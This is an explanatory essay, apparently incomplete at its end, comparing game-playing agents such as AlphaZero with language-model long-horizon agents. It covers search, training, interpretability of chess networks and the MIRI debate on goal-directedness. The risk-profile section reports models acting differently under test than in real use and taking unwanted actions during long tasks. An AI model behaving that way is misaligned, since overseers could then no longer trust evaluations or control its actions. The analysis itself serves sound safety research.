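# How the risks of game-playing AI compare with those of general long-horizon agents

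## What are game-playing agents and general long-horizon agents?

Game-playing agents are programs that choose moves to win a game. The best known is AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind presented in 2017. Given only the rules, it learned by playing against itself (self-play) and beat a champion program in each of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. General long-horizon agents are newer. They take on many kinds of tasks in many settings and work through long sequences of steps. In 2026 nearly all of them are built around a language model, a system trained on text, like the one behind ChatGPT.

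AlphaZero is a narrow agent, meaning that it chooses actions towards an objective in one fixed kind of environment. That environment is also a bounded domain, because the rules of chess fix every possible position and move in advance. A general agent can pursue many kinds of objective across many kinds of environment, including new ones. Arguments about the dangers of AI often draw conclusions about general agents from narrow ones, and these arguments are weak without a clear idea of what the two kinds of system are. For example, some people argue that because a chess program relentlessly pursues checkmate, a more capable system might pursue something worse in the same way. Others argue that because a chess program has never done anything except play chess, there is no reason to expect trouble from its successors.

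### The vocabulary, in one game of chess

Most of the terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score. A single game can illustrate nearly all of them. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) includes ten games between AlphaZero and Stockfish, the champion chess program of 2016. In the first game, Stockfish played white, opened with its king's pawn, and resigned after 67 moves on each side.

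The agent is the learner and decision-maker, here AlphaZero. The environment is everything outside the agent that it interacts with, which here means the board, the rules and Stockfish. Stockfish is included because, for AlphaZero, its replies are part of what happens after a move. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* counts anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, including the calculation of the agent's score, even if the agent knows exactly how it is calculated.

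A state is the situation at a given moment. In chess, it includes the board position and some of the game's history, because a position that occurs for the third time is a draw and a player who has moved the king can no longer castle. AlphaZero's input therefore includes the last eight positions, castling rights and various counts, encoded as 119 eight-by-eight grids. An action is a move, and AlphaZero's output gives a probability to each of 4,672 moves, with zero for any that the rules forbid. The policy is the rule an agent uses to turn what it observes into an action. It may choose a single move or give a probability to each.

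The reward is a number that the environment returns after each action, and training aims to make the total as large as possible. In chess the natural choice is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end. On move 13 of the game, Stockfish gave up a knight for two pawns. AlphaZero's capture of that knight had a reward of zero, like every other move it made until the resignation, which counts as +1. The textbook chapter is firm about this: a program that earns reward for captures may find a way to take pieces at the cost of the game. The sum of the rewards still to come is the return,

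G_t = R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + … + R_T,

where T is the last step. In chess every term but the last is zero, so the return is just the result. The objective is the quantity that training or search is set up to increase, which for AlphaZero is the expected result.

An episode is one complete run, in this case one game. Then the pieces go back to their starting squares, and the next game begins independently of how the last one ended. (The +1 against Stockfish changed nothing in AlphaZero, whose training was already over. The results of the 44 million training games before it were what had shaped the program.)

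Chess has too many positions for any program to store the best move for each. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) uses board games to explain the usual solution, a neural network. This is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that gives approximate answers even for positions it wasn't trained on. AlphaZero's network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. A tree search examines possible continuations and uses both outputs to choose a move.

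### From Deep Blue to OpenAI Five

In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion. One part of its design looked ahead through possible moves, and another scored each resulting position using features that human experts had picked by hand. Plaat traces this design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. The same design made little progress at Go. Go programs improved in 2006 with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples continuations instead of trying them all. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo combined this search with neural networks and beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest human players, four games to one, about ten years earlier than experts had expected. AlphaGo had learned partly from records of human games. AlphaZero used no human games and applied one algorithm to three games, though DeepMind trained a separate copy for each. In 2019, MuZero planned with a learned model of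 the game, without needing the rules in advance. By then, two projects had moved on to video games in which much of the map is hidden and players don't take turns. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached professional level at StarCraft II after training in a league of rival agents. OpenAI Five, which used five copies of a network to control a team's five characters, beat the reigning Dota 2 world champions two games to none in April 2019 (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

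### What a language-model agent is

A language model by itself responds to text with more text, then stops. An agent runs the model in a loop. Suppose someone asks an agent to find out why a program keeps crashing and fix it. Ordinary software passes the model this instruction and a list of tools, such as a command line, a file editor and a web browser. The model writes a request to use a tool, the software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model reads the longer text and writes its next request. This continues until the model declares the job finished or the budget runs out. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) describes the same loop of tool calls, feedback and revised plans. *KLong* (2026), a paper on training such agents for very long tasks, describes the language model as the "brain" to which designers attach memory, tools and planning.

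Agents need memory because a long job involves more text than a model can read at once. Some systems keep written notes of past experience, while others, such as the agent Voyager, store reusable skills. Storing a fact may be easier than deciding when to bring it back into a job that is already under way, which is the main focus of *Remember When It Matters*.

The terms used for the chess game apply a little loosely to general long-horizon agents. The model is the policy, a tool call is an action, and the text so far is what the agent observes. The term "reward" fits less well. Reward may have shaped the model during training, but nothing has to compute it while the agent works, and the task is whatever someone typed. The environment also doesn't reset when an episode ends, so a file the agent deletes stays deleted.

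Researchers test general long-horizon agents on command-line work, machine-learning engineering, and conversations in which the agent must serve a user while following a set of rules. This is a wider range of tasks than any game-playing agent has had. However, the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found agents less reliable on projects with many steps, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

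### Three meanings of "long horizon"

A task has a long horizon when it requires many dependent steps before anyone can judge success. People measure the length in steps, clock time, or the time a skilled human would need. These measures can differ so much that "long-horizon agent" can mean quite different things. OpenAI Five is a good case for comparing them because it is the game-playing agent that best fits the term.

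OpenAI Five can be called a long-horizon agent because of the number of steps it takes in a game. Dota 2 runs at 30 frames a second for about 45 minutes, and OpenAI Five acts on every fourth frame, which makes roughly 20,000 steps a game. Berner and colleagues compare this with 80 moves for chess and 150 for Go, so by their count a Dota 2 game has about 250 times as many steps as a chess game. When OpenAI (2018) announced the system, it put chess at under 40 moves, apparently counting a white move and the black reply as one.

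But designers choose what counts as a step. Had OpenAI Five acted on every frame, the same match would have had 80,000 steps and been no harder to plan. The textbook chapter's examples of a single step range from sending a voltage to a motor to deciding to go to graduate school. OpenAI also pointed out that most single actions in Dota matter little, while nearly every move in chess or Go is strategic. Much of the feedback in Dota also came long before the end of a match, because training rewarded kills, gold and the like as well as winning. In an experiment on one-against-one Dota, a program rewarded only for the result learned about ten times more slowly and did not reach the level of the best version of the program.

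Still, there is a real finding about horizons here, and the fact that it comes from a game is no reason to wave it away. The training discounted the future: a reward k steps ahead counted for γ^k of its face value, with γ a number just below 1. Berner and colleagues convert this into a length of time,

H = T / (1 − γ),

where T is the game time per step, 0.133 seconds. A γ of 0.9993 gives about three minutes. When they resumed training with longer horizons the win rate rose, with shrinking gains, up to the longest they tried, 6 to 12 minutes. Yet each update of the network looked at a window of only 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds of play, as *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) notes, and the result could play for an hour. Many researchers, those at OpenAI included, had thought that long horizons would need fundamentally new methods. Existing methods at a much larger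 scale turned out to be enough for this one.

Ranking the games by clock time gives a different order. AlphaZero and Stockfish had a minute for each move, so their 134 single moves could have taken more than two hours, well over the length of a Dota match. The same game would have lasted about five seconds in AlphaZero's training, at 40 milliseconds a move. The length of training is also a poor guide to how far ahead an agent plans. By OpenAI's count, OpenAI Five played about 45,000 years of Dota in ten months, but each game started afresh, so it never needed to plan beyond a single game.

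The length of a language-model agent's task is usually measured by the time a skilled human would need, because that depends on the task and not the machine. According to the February 2026 International AI Safety Report, quoted in barnoldlaw's *AI Safety* (2026), coding agents could reliably complete some tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. That time has grown a good deal since. The best-known measurements come from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. This measure adds little for Dota, because the game sets the pace and people also need 45 minutes.

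OpenAI Five has a very long horizon in steps and a modest one by the other two measures. It also acts only inside the simulator. At each step it receives about 16,000 numbers from the game engine and returns an order to move, attack or use an ability. Hand-written scripts buy its equipment. In 2018 OpenAI hoped that systems able to master complex video games would be "highly general, with applications outside of games", but the system that beat the champions could play only 17 of the game's 117 characters. Berner and colleagues suggested that their methods would extend to any two-team contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss, provided that hundreds of thousands of copies can run in simulation at once. That class includes many games but not a week of office work. A long horizon does not by itself widen the domain in which a system can act.

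### What goes into a risk profile

A system's risk profile is distinct from its capability and covers the ways it can fail, how far the harm can reach, how easily people can notice the failure, and how easily they can stop it. These factors vary separately. For example, a program that moves money and goes wrong once in a million transactions may still be more dangerous than a chatbot that is wrong every day.

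All of this is easy for OpenAI Five. When OpenAI opened the system to the public for four days in 2019, it lost 42 of 7,257 games. Each failure was a lost game, with no harm beyond the match. The final screen showed the loss, and anyone could have closed the program.

An agent with tools can fail through incompetence too, but it can also competently do something nobody asked for, and the harm can extend as far as its tools and permissions allow. Its failures are also harder to notice. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long-running tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that existing tests had missed. According to OpenAI, the persistence that makes a model useful also gives it more chances to take unwanted actions. Some models can also tell a test from real use and behave differently in the two, according to AAP's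 *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, so a clean test result is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI paused access to its model, added monitoring of whole runs and gave users more control before restoring access to a few of them. Pausing an agent does not by itself undo what it has already done.

We still need to answer three questions before we can draw conclusions about the general agent from the chess program. First, what does a game-playing agent pursue, and is "pursue" the right word? Second, how do general agents differ, besides handling more tasks? Third, does mastery of a game make a capable general agent with lasting goals more likely, and is AlphaZero's harmless record any reason to think such an agent would be safe?

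## How does AlphaZero choose a move, and where is its objective?

AlphaZero's objective, the expected result of the game, enters the program at a few points. These are easiest to find by following a single move from the network's first guess through the search.

### From a position to a move

In symbols, the network's two outputs for a position s are

(p, v) = f_θ(s),

where θ stands for all of the network's weights, p is the list of move probabilities, and v is the estimated result for the player whose turn it is, between −1 and +1. A v of 0 can mean a dead draw or an even chance of winning and losing, because AlphaZero's designers counted a draw as halfway between the two. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program they adapted, had estimated only the chance of winning.

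The network could play alone by always choosing the most probable move, but Silver and colleagues combined it with a Monte Carlo tree search, which ran 800 simulations before every move in training. The search builds a tree whose root is the current position and whose branches are moves. For each move in the tree, the program stores its prior P (the probability the network gave it), its visits (the number of simulations that have passed through it), and Q (the average value of the positions those simulations reached).

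A simulation starts at the root and walks down the tree. At each position it takes the move with the highest score,

Q + c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + visits),

where the total counts the visits to all the moves from that position. When the walk arrives at a position that is not yet in the tree, the program adds it and runs the network on it once. The new p supplies the priors for the moves that could follow. The new v goes back up the path, where every move gains a visit and has its Q averaged again with the new value included. What is good for one player is equally bad for the other, so the value changes sign at each step up.

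Q reflects how well a move has done so far. The rest of the score is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly but the search has barely examined, and it shrinks as the search visits a move more often. The constant c sets the balance between the two. Suppose a position has three legal moves, the search has made 15 visits, and c is 1.5.

| Move | Prior P | Visits | Average value Q | Bonus | Score |
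|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.264 | 0.364 |
| B | 0.3 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.349 | 0.549 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.581 | 0.631 |

Move C has the lowest prior and the lowest average, yet the next simulation examines it, since a single visit is very little evidence. Say the network values the new position at −0.6 for the player choosing. The Q of move C falls to (0.05 − 0.6)/2 = −0.275, and its score drops to 0.125. Move B now leads with 0.560, so the search examines B next. (The real c is about 1.25 and rises very slowly with the number of visits, according to the paper on MuZero, AlphaZero's successor. With 1.25 the search would make the same two choices.)

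After the last simulation, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits. This is usually safer than playing the move with the highest Q, whose average might be high only because of two or three lucky evaluations. During training, it instead picks moves at random in proportion to their visits and adds noise to the priors at the root, so that it sometimes tries moves the network rates poorly.

Stockfish assumes that each side will find its best reply and passes the value of that reply up the tree, whereas AlphaZero averages the values of the positions it searches. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging suits a neural network better, because the network sometimes misjudges a position. Averaging tends to cancel these errors out, while taking the best value at each level carries the largest ones to the root. AlphaZero also searches far fewer positions, about 80,000 a second in chess against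 Stockfish's 70 million, because the priors direct its search to a small part of the tree.

### How the network learns

The search also produces the material for training. Suppose that after 800 simulations moves A, B and C have 200, 560 and 40 visits. As shares of the total, these are 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05, a list that Silver and colleagues call π. The network had given the same moves 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so by the standard of the search it had underrated B. The program stores the position with its π and plays on. When the game ends, the rules supply the result, z, which is +1, 0 or −1. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss,

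l = (z − v)² − π · log p + λ‖θ‖².

The term (z − v)² penalises a wrong forecast. If v was 0.15 and the player went on to lose, the term is (−1 − 0.15)², or about 1.32, and training lowers v a little for positions like this one. To compute −π · log p, the program multiplies each move's share of the visits by the logarithm of its probability, adds up the products and reverses the sign. The result here is about 1.10. It would reach its minimum, about 0.75, if p matched π exactly, so training moves the network's first guess towards the search's result. The last term, regularisation, is a small constant λ times the sum of the squared weights. It keeps the weights from growing large and makes the network less likely to memorise accidents of its training games.

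Better guesses then make the next search stronger, which produces better training data. Training starts from random weights, so at first the guesses are useless and the only reliable information is the result of each game.

Training AlphaZero took a great deal of computing. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game, running 700,000 steps on batches of 4,096 positions. They used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to play the games and 64 newer ones to update the network. The chess copy surpassed Stockfish after four hours and finished training after nine. Shogi took 12 hours and 24 million games, and Go took 34 hours and 21 million games.

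In the 100-game matches that followed, AlphaZero beat Stockfish at chess with 28 wins, 25 of them as White, and 72 draws. In shogi, it won 90 games, lost eight and drew two against Elmo, the 2017 champion program. In Go, it won 60 games and lost 40 against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. *Science* published a later version of the paper in 2018.

### MuZero: planning without the rules

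AlphaZero needs the rules of the game while it searches, to determine which position follows a move, which moves are legal, and when the game is over (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*). MuZero, the program introduced in that paper, replaces the rules inside the search tree with a model it learns from experience.

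The substitute consists of three learned functions. A representation function turns the recent board positions, or video-game screens, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns the next hidden state and a predicted reward. A prediction function gives p and v for any hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does for a real position. The search works much as before, except that every node below the root is a hidden state generated by the dynamics function.

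Nothing in training requires those numbers to describe a chessboard. Training takes stretches of real games, runs their moves through the dynamics function five at a time, and penalises any mismatch between the predictions and the actual rewards, results and visit shares from the search. MuZero still receives a list of legal moves at the root. Deeper in the tree it could in principle consider an illegal move, but the network soon learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur. The search can continue past checkmate, because training teaches the network to keep giving the same value after the game ends.

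MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. The same algorithm also set a record on a set of 57 Atari video games, where the reward was the game's own score. In Go, the learned model still worked well in searches about 100 times longer than those used in training. In Atari, more search stopped helping after about 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest this may be because the model was less accurate there.

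A later analysis, *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), found that the errors in MuZero's model grow quickly with the number of steps it predicts ahead, even for MuZero's own style of play, and that the model predicts values poorly for unfamiliar styles. So the model is good enough for choosing MuZero's moves, which is all it was trained for, but it's a poor substitute for the rules in general.

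### Where the objective enters

In training, the objective enters through z, the score the rules give the final position. The loss trains v to predict z. The search sends most of its simulations towards moves with high values, and the loss trains p to match the resulting visit counts. If the designers had scored losses as +1 and wins as −1, the same algorithm would have learned to get itself checkmated. A checkmate in two moves and a checkmate in fifty both score +1, so the objective doesn't favour the quicker win.

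After training, AlphaZero receives no reward and its weights no longer change. Its objective is then partly in the weights and partly in the search. The search contains the rules of the game, which determine the score whenever a simulation reaches the end of a game, regardless of the network's estimate. It also contains an instruction to favour moves with high values. The network's output v is only a forecast of the result, so AlphaZero plays to win partly because its programmers included that instruction. With the opposite instruction, a program using the same network would steer towards lost positions, as far as the priors allowed.

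MuZero follows the same instruction without the rulebook, so during play its only information about who is winning comes from its learned functions. The designers of both programs could also add rules that were not part of the objective. For example, Silver and colleagues set AlphaZero to resign a match game when its estimated win rate fell to 5%.

The probabilities p are harder to interpret. The network learns them by imitating a search that looked for wins, so they reflect that objective much as a habit can reflect the purpose for which someone formed it. Playing the most probable move involves no explicit comparison of results, but it can still work very well. MuZero performed well at Atari even with a single simulation, when p alone selects the move. An observer who sees only the moves cannot easily tell whether a program searched for a win or simply played the most probable move.

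If winning is represented as a goal inside the network, the network should contain an estimate of who is winning, and its choice of move should depend on that estimate. The network meets the first condition by design, because v is such an estimate. Experiments are needed to test whether its choice of move depends on the estimate.

### Concepts inside the network

The earliest of these experiments examined AlphaZero's chess knowledge rather than its goals. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) used probes, which are simple formulas meant to compute a chess concept, such as whether a player still has both bishops, from the activity in one layer of the network. If a probe succeeds on new positions, the layer holds that information in an accessible form. The researchers tested the parts of Stockfish's hand-written evaluation and 116 concepts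 of their own on positions from 100,000 human games, and repeated the tests across layers and stages of training.

Many human concepts appeared in AlphaZero's network, although it had never trained on a human game. They often emerged only after about 32,000 of the run's million training steps. The match with human ideas was imperfect, and in places it got worse. Stockfish's measure of threats became easier to read out of the network as AlphaZero improved, and then harder again.

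A probe of this kind shows that information is present in the network, but the network may never use it. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that such methods show correlation, not causation. For example, finding "the opponent can give checkmate next move" in layer ten does not establish that this information affects the choice of move.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that humans do not have. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search favoured with lines it had rejected, and found directions in the network's activity that separated the two. They kept the directions that were absent from human games and that helped another program learn. In one example, most players would capture with a rook to press the attack on Black's weakened king, but AlphaZero withdraws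 its queen to regroup on the other side of the board.

They then gave four leading grandmasters puzzles built on these concepts, showed them AlphaZero's analysis, and tested them on new puzzles. Their preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), reports that the players' shares of correct answers rose after the lesson from 0 to 42%, 33 to 58%, 25 to 42%, and 38 to 44%. But each player attempted only 12 or 16 puzzles per test, so the gains amount to five, three, two and one extra correct answers. An answer counted as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's, and no comparison group took both tests without the lesson.

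The preprint also reports a causal test in which Schut and colleagues pushed the network's activity in the direction of a known concept. With this change, the network solved more puzzles that called for that concept, so at least some of these directions affect play.

Schut and colleagues assume that AlphaZero has one terminal goal, the best possible result, and that particular positions give rise to instrumental subgoals that help achieve it, such as trapping a piece or controlling more of the board. This is a reasonable description of how the program works, though it is an assumption of the study rather than a finding. The concepts are evidence about the subgoals, but they don't show whether the network contains a separate representation of winning that the subgoals serve.

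### Looking ahead without a search

Networks can play strong chess without a search program. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network with 270 million weights on Stockfish's evaluations. According to *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), the network reached 2750 on the Elo scale of playing strength, but fell close to amateur level at Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row. Because checkmate wins in both games, a network that worked out how to win from first principles should not suffer so much from an unusual starting position. Some of its strength therefore probably came from familiarity with standard chess positions.

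Such networks do not rely on familiarity alone, however. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. They switched off its search to examine only the network that proposes moves. In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. They asked whether the network already represents the rook move when it chooses the knight move.

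Leela's network keeps separate activity for each of the 64 squares, which makes this testable. Jenner and colleagues ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board, then copied the activity for one square from the altered run into the original. In the tenth layer, copying the square where the later move would land (h4 in the example) reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest reduction from any square with no special role in the puzzle averaged 0.55.

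They also found a component in the twelfth layer that often carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. Zeroing just one number in this component, out of about 1.5 million of the same type, cut the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could predict the player's move after next from the network's activity with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy.

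This is good evidence that the network represents future moves and uses them, but weaker evidence that it has a goal. Jenner and colleagues selected 22,500 hard puzzles, out of 900,000, that Leela solved and a weaker network did not, so they make no claim about ordinary positions. They also followed one line of play at a time, and did not test whether the network compares several lines and picks the one with the best result, which would link its look-ahead to winning.

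Diogo Cruz's *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) found further components involved in Leela's look-ahead. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that a single component in Maia-3, another chess network, suppresses aimless knight moves. Such a component can improve play without any representation of the game's objective.

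### When the network finds the win and plays something else

The most direct evidence on whether the move depends on an estimate of winning comes from Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They used the same Leela network and read a provisional choice of move from each of its 15 layers. In many puzzles, a middle layer ranked the winning move first but the final output ranked a different move first. Using filters much like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate.

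The look-ahead worked normally in these positions, but the last layers gave more weight to safety and shifted towards cautious moves. Of the forgotten solutions, 87% involve giving up material. When Sandmann and colleagues altered the network's activity so that the opponent's threats counted for less, it found the winning move in 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. They conclude that a preference for safe play, which is sensible in most games, had overridden a correct calculation.

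Leela also has an output like AlphaZero's v. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, this output gave better winning chances after the correct move than after the move the network chose. So the network can estimate that one move leads to a better result and still propose another. The comparison is slightly unfair because the network had not made these estimates when it chose its move. Sandmann and colleagues obtained them by playing each move and evaluating the new position. Still, if the proposed move followed from a reliable internal estimate of who would win, such disagreements should be rare in positions where the network has already found the winning line.

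The objective did not cause these mistakes either. Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, and on average it gave 93% of its visits to the correct move. If those positions had come up in training, the loss would have pushed the network towards the solution. They probably never did, and the network carried over a tendency to play cautiously from positions where caution works better.

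With its search turned back on, Leela finds the winning moves again if it has enough simulations. The search makes the comparison missing from the network's first proposal by trying the move, evaluating what follows and shifting its visits towards the better result.

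## Does a chess program want to win?

People who agree about every step of AlphaZero's search can still disagree about whether it wants to win. They disagree partly about what "want" means and partly about how more general systems will behave, and the second question could be tested.

### The behavioural view

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research organisation that expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. Part of its argument is that such an AI will pursue goals. MIRI's *The Problem* uses the chess program Stockfish as its main illustration of this. Stockfish never goes easy on an opponent, and if someone blocks its plan, it immediately finds another. MIRI calls this goal-oriented behaviour, which only means that a system persistently changes the world in ways that lead to a particular long-term outcome. A system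 can do this without feelings or anything like human desire.

MIRI also holds that solving problems over a long horizon is "essentially the same thing" as goal-oriented behaviour. In a large world full of surprises, plans keep failing, so anything that finishes a long job must be good at getting round obstacles and must keep returning to the same target. MIRI thinks this explains why people found systems like ChatGPT both rather aimless and bad at long projects, such as writing a series of novels with plenty of foreshadowing. If MIRI is right, agents will behave more like Stockfish as they get better at long tasks.

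In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Nate Soares of MIRI says that an AI "wants" an outcome, in what he calls the behaviourist sense, if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. Other researchers call much the same property goal-directedness. Soares borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. Nobody says that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but if one spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, it would make sense to talk about its goals, whatever was happening inside it.

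A chess program meets this definition within the game. Soares equates the ability to win however the opponent moves with the ability to steer the board into positions where the opponent is in checkmate. Programs can meet the definition to different degrees, and Leela meets it better with its search on than with its network alone. AlphaZero meets it even though part of its objective is an instruction its programmers wrote into the search.

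### The case against

*Chess bots do not have goals*, a forum post replying to MIRI, rejects this way of talking. The post points out that a chess program receives nothing for winning once its training is over. The program doesn't look for more games to win, try to frustrate a human opponent, or bait a weak one into mistakes. If the opponent makes an illegal move, it neither claims the game nor cheats in return. The poster argues that a bigger network or longer training would not change this, because training never rewarded such actions and any part of the network that dealt with the outside world would be wasted.

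The lack of reward after training proves little, since the search still favours moves with high values. The claim about baiting is true of AlphaZero because self-play trains it to value positions by how a game between equals would end, so a trap that would only catch a beginner adds no value. Other programs could play differently. cosmobobak, who wrote a highly ranked chess engine, describes a kind of optimal play that never turns a theoretical win into a draw or a draw into a loss, and otherwise chooses arbitrarily. He expects that a player who steered towards positions with more chances for the opponent to blunder would do better, even against Stockfish. A program that starts without its queen has little choice but to play this way, because it can hardly beat a competent player who makes no mistakes. The writer Gwern's *'AI chess' directory* lists a 2025 essay by Järviniemi on the "adversarialness"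 of playing against one such program, LeelaQueenOdds.

The poster's main argument, which does not depend on any of this, is that many different goals lead to the same moves on legal chess positions. One program's goal might be to win the current game, another's to win as many games as possible over its lifetime, and a third's to make its owner famous for having a strong chess program. During a game, all three would play the best move they could find. They would differ only away from the board, where the second might look for weak opponents and the third might tamper with the rating list. Training on legal positions cannot distinguish between them, because they would all get the same results. According to the poster, only a few of the goals that fit the training would look like trying to win in the wider world, and nothing in training favours those few.

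The poster says that a system has a goal only if a simple description of that goal predicts its behaviour. "It is trying to win" predicts a chess program's moves very well. The same description predicts the program's behaviour in the wider world badly, because the program takes none of the many actions there that would help it win.

One commenter used a similar point to pose a dilemma for Soares. A chess program does nothing to stop someone from flipping over the board or refusing to make its moves. If we say that it still wants to win, then wanting in this sense implies nothing about behaviour in the real world. If we say that it doesn't, then a system can make excellent long-term plans without wanting anything.

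I think the first option is the better reading of Soares's definition, but it needs a limit that he leaves vague. If someone rearranges the pieces and enters the new position, the program keeps playing to win from there. It can deal with any obstacle that takes the form of a legal position, but no others. When we claim that a system wants something, we should therefore say which obstacles it can overcome.

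### What the two sides expect of Stockfish

In reply to the post, a MIRI staff member who had worked on *The Problem* said that chess programs are safe because their action space is very small, not because they lack goals. A person could list everything a chess program can output and check that none of it could kill anybody, which nobody can do for a system that can write any text or run any command. The staff member had never heard anyone at MIRI claim that a chess program would become dangerous with enough training. They said *The Problem* used the example to show that a machine can outdo people at a thinking task and keep to one aim throughout a long game.

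The two sides expect the same things of Stockfish. Neither thinks that it will look for extra games or resent an illegal move. The poster accepts that, among legal moves, the program optimises winning or something close to it. The MIRI staff member accepts that present-day general systems may not pursue their goals very robustly. They disagree about Stockfish only on whether to use the word "goal" for something that doesn't extend beyond the game. The poster complains that MIRI uses the word about 80 times without defining it. This is a little unfair, since MIRI does say what it means by goal-oriented behaviour, but a reader could easily conclude that Stockfish has a goal in a richer sense.

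They disagree about why chess programs are harmless, and this has consequences for other systems. The poster came to think that narrow training matters more than the small number of outputs. A language model can output any text, but the poster predicts that one trained to play chess might become very good without any desire to win appearing in its actions or its descriptions of itself.

In the discussion of Soares's post, one commenter expected a different result if the training were extreme enough. A model that knows about the world has ways to avoid losing that have nothing to do with chess, and it might learn to use them if trained hard enough never to lose. Another commenter pointed out that the easiest way is to refuse to play. The two predictions describe different behaviour from the same system, so the dispute is no longer about a word.

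### A number for goal-directedness

According to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, we are justified in treating a system as having beliefs and goals when doing so helps us predict what it will do. This helps with chess programs. Someone who could never follow AlphaZero's calculations can still predict that it will take an undefended queen, unless the queen is a trap.

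Researchers have tried to express this idea mathematically. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method by Orseau and colleagues (2018), which gives a probability that an observed system is an "agent" rather than a "device". An agent here usually takes the best action for some goal and occasionally a random one. The method gives simpler goals more weight before taking any behaviour into account, which is close to the forum poster's demand for a simple description.

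MacDermott and colleagues' own measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It asks how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. For a single choice between n actions, it comes to

MEG = max over β of E[log p_β(a | s)] − log(1/n), with p_β(a | s) proportional to exp(β · U(a, s)).

Here s is the situation, a is the action, and U(a, s) is the action's expected utility, meaning how well it serves the supposed goal. p_β is the probability that an agent with that goal would take each action, and β is the agent's competence. At β = 0 the predicted agent acts at random, and as β grows it takes the best action more reliably. The measure uses whichever β best fits the real behaviour, so a clumsy system can still count as goal-directed. E is the average over what the system actually does. The formula for p_β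 is exponential because, of all the ways to reach a given level of success, this one is the most random, so using it requires as few assumptions as possible about the system beyond the goal.

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse in a corridor that has cheese at either the left or the right end. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting β is log 2, which predicts exactly that behaviour, and the average log-probability of the mouse's choices is −0.50. Random guessing would give log(1/2), or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum, and one that ignored it would score zero. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because the measure doesn't distinguish between pursuing an outcome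 and avoiding it. MacDermott and colleagues note that giving a negative score to anything that does worse than chance could fix this.

Scores add up over a sequence of decisions. In a chess position with 30 legal moves and only one winning move, a program that always found the winning move would gain log 30, or about 3.4, for that decision alone. A strong chess program would therefore be highly goal-directed towards the result of the game, as MIRI says.

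But the measure also supports the forum poster. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for any outcome its decisions cannot affect. A program that can only output chess moves into a simulated game cannot affect how many games it will play next year, so it scores zero for the goal of playing more of them, however good its chess is. We also can't use a high score for winning to work out which of the three imaginary programs we have, because they all make the same moves and so get the same score. To tell them apart, someone would have to give them choices in which their goals conflict, which can't be done within chess.

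### Must a capable agent have wants of its own?

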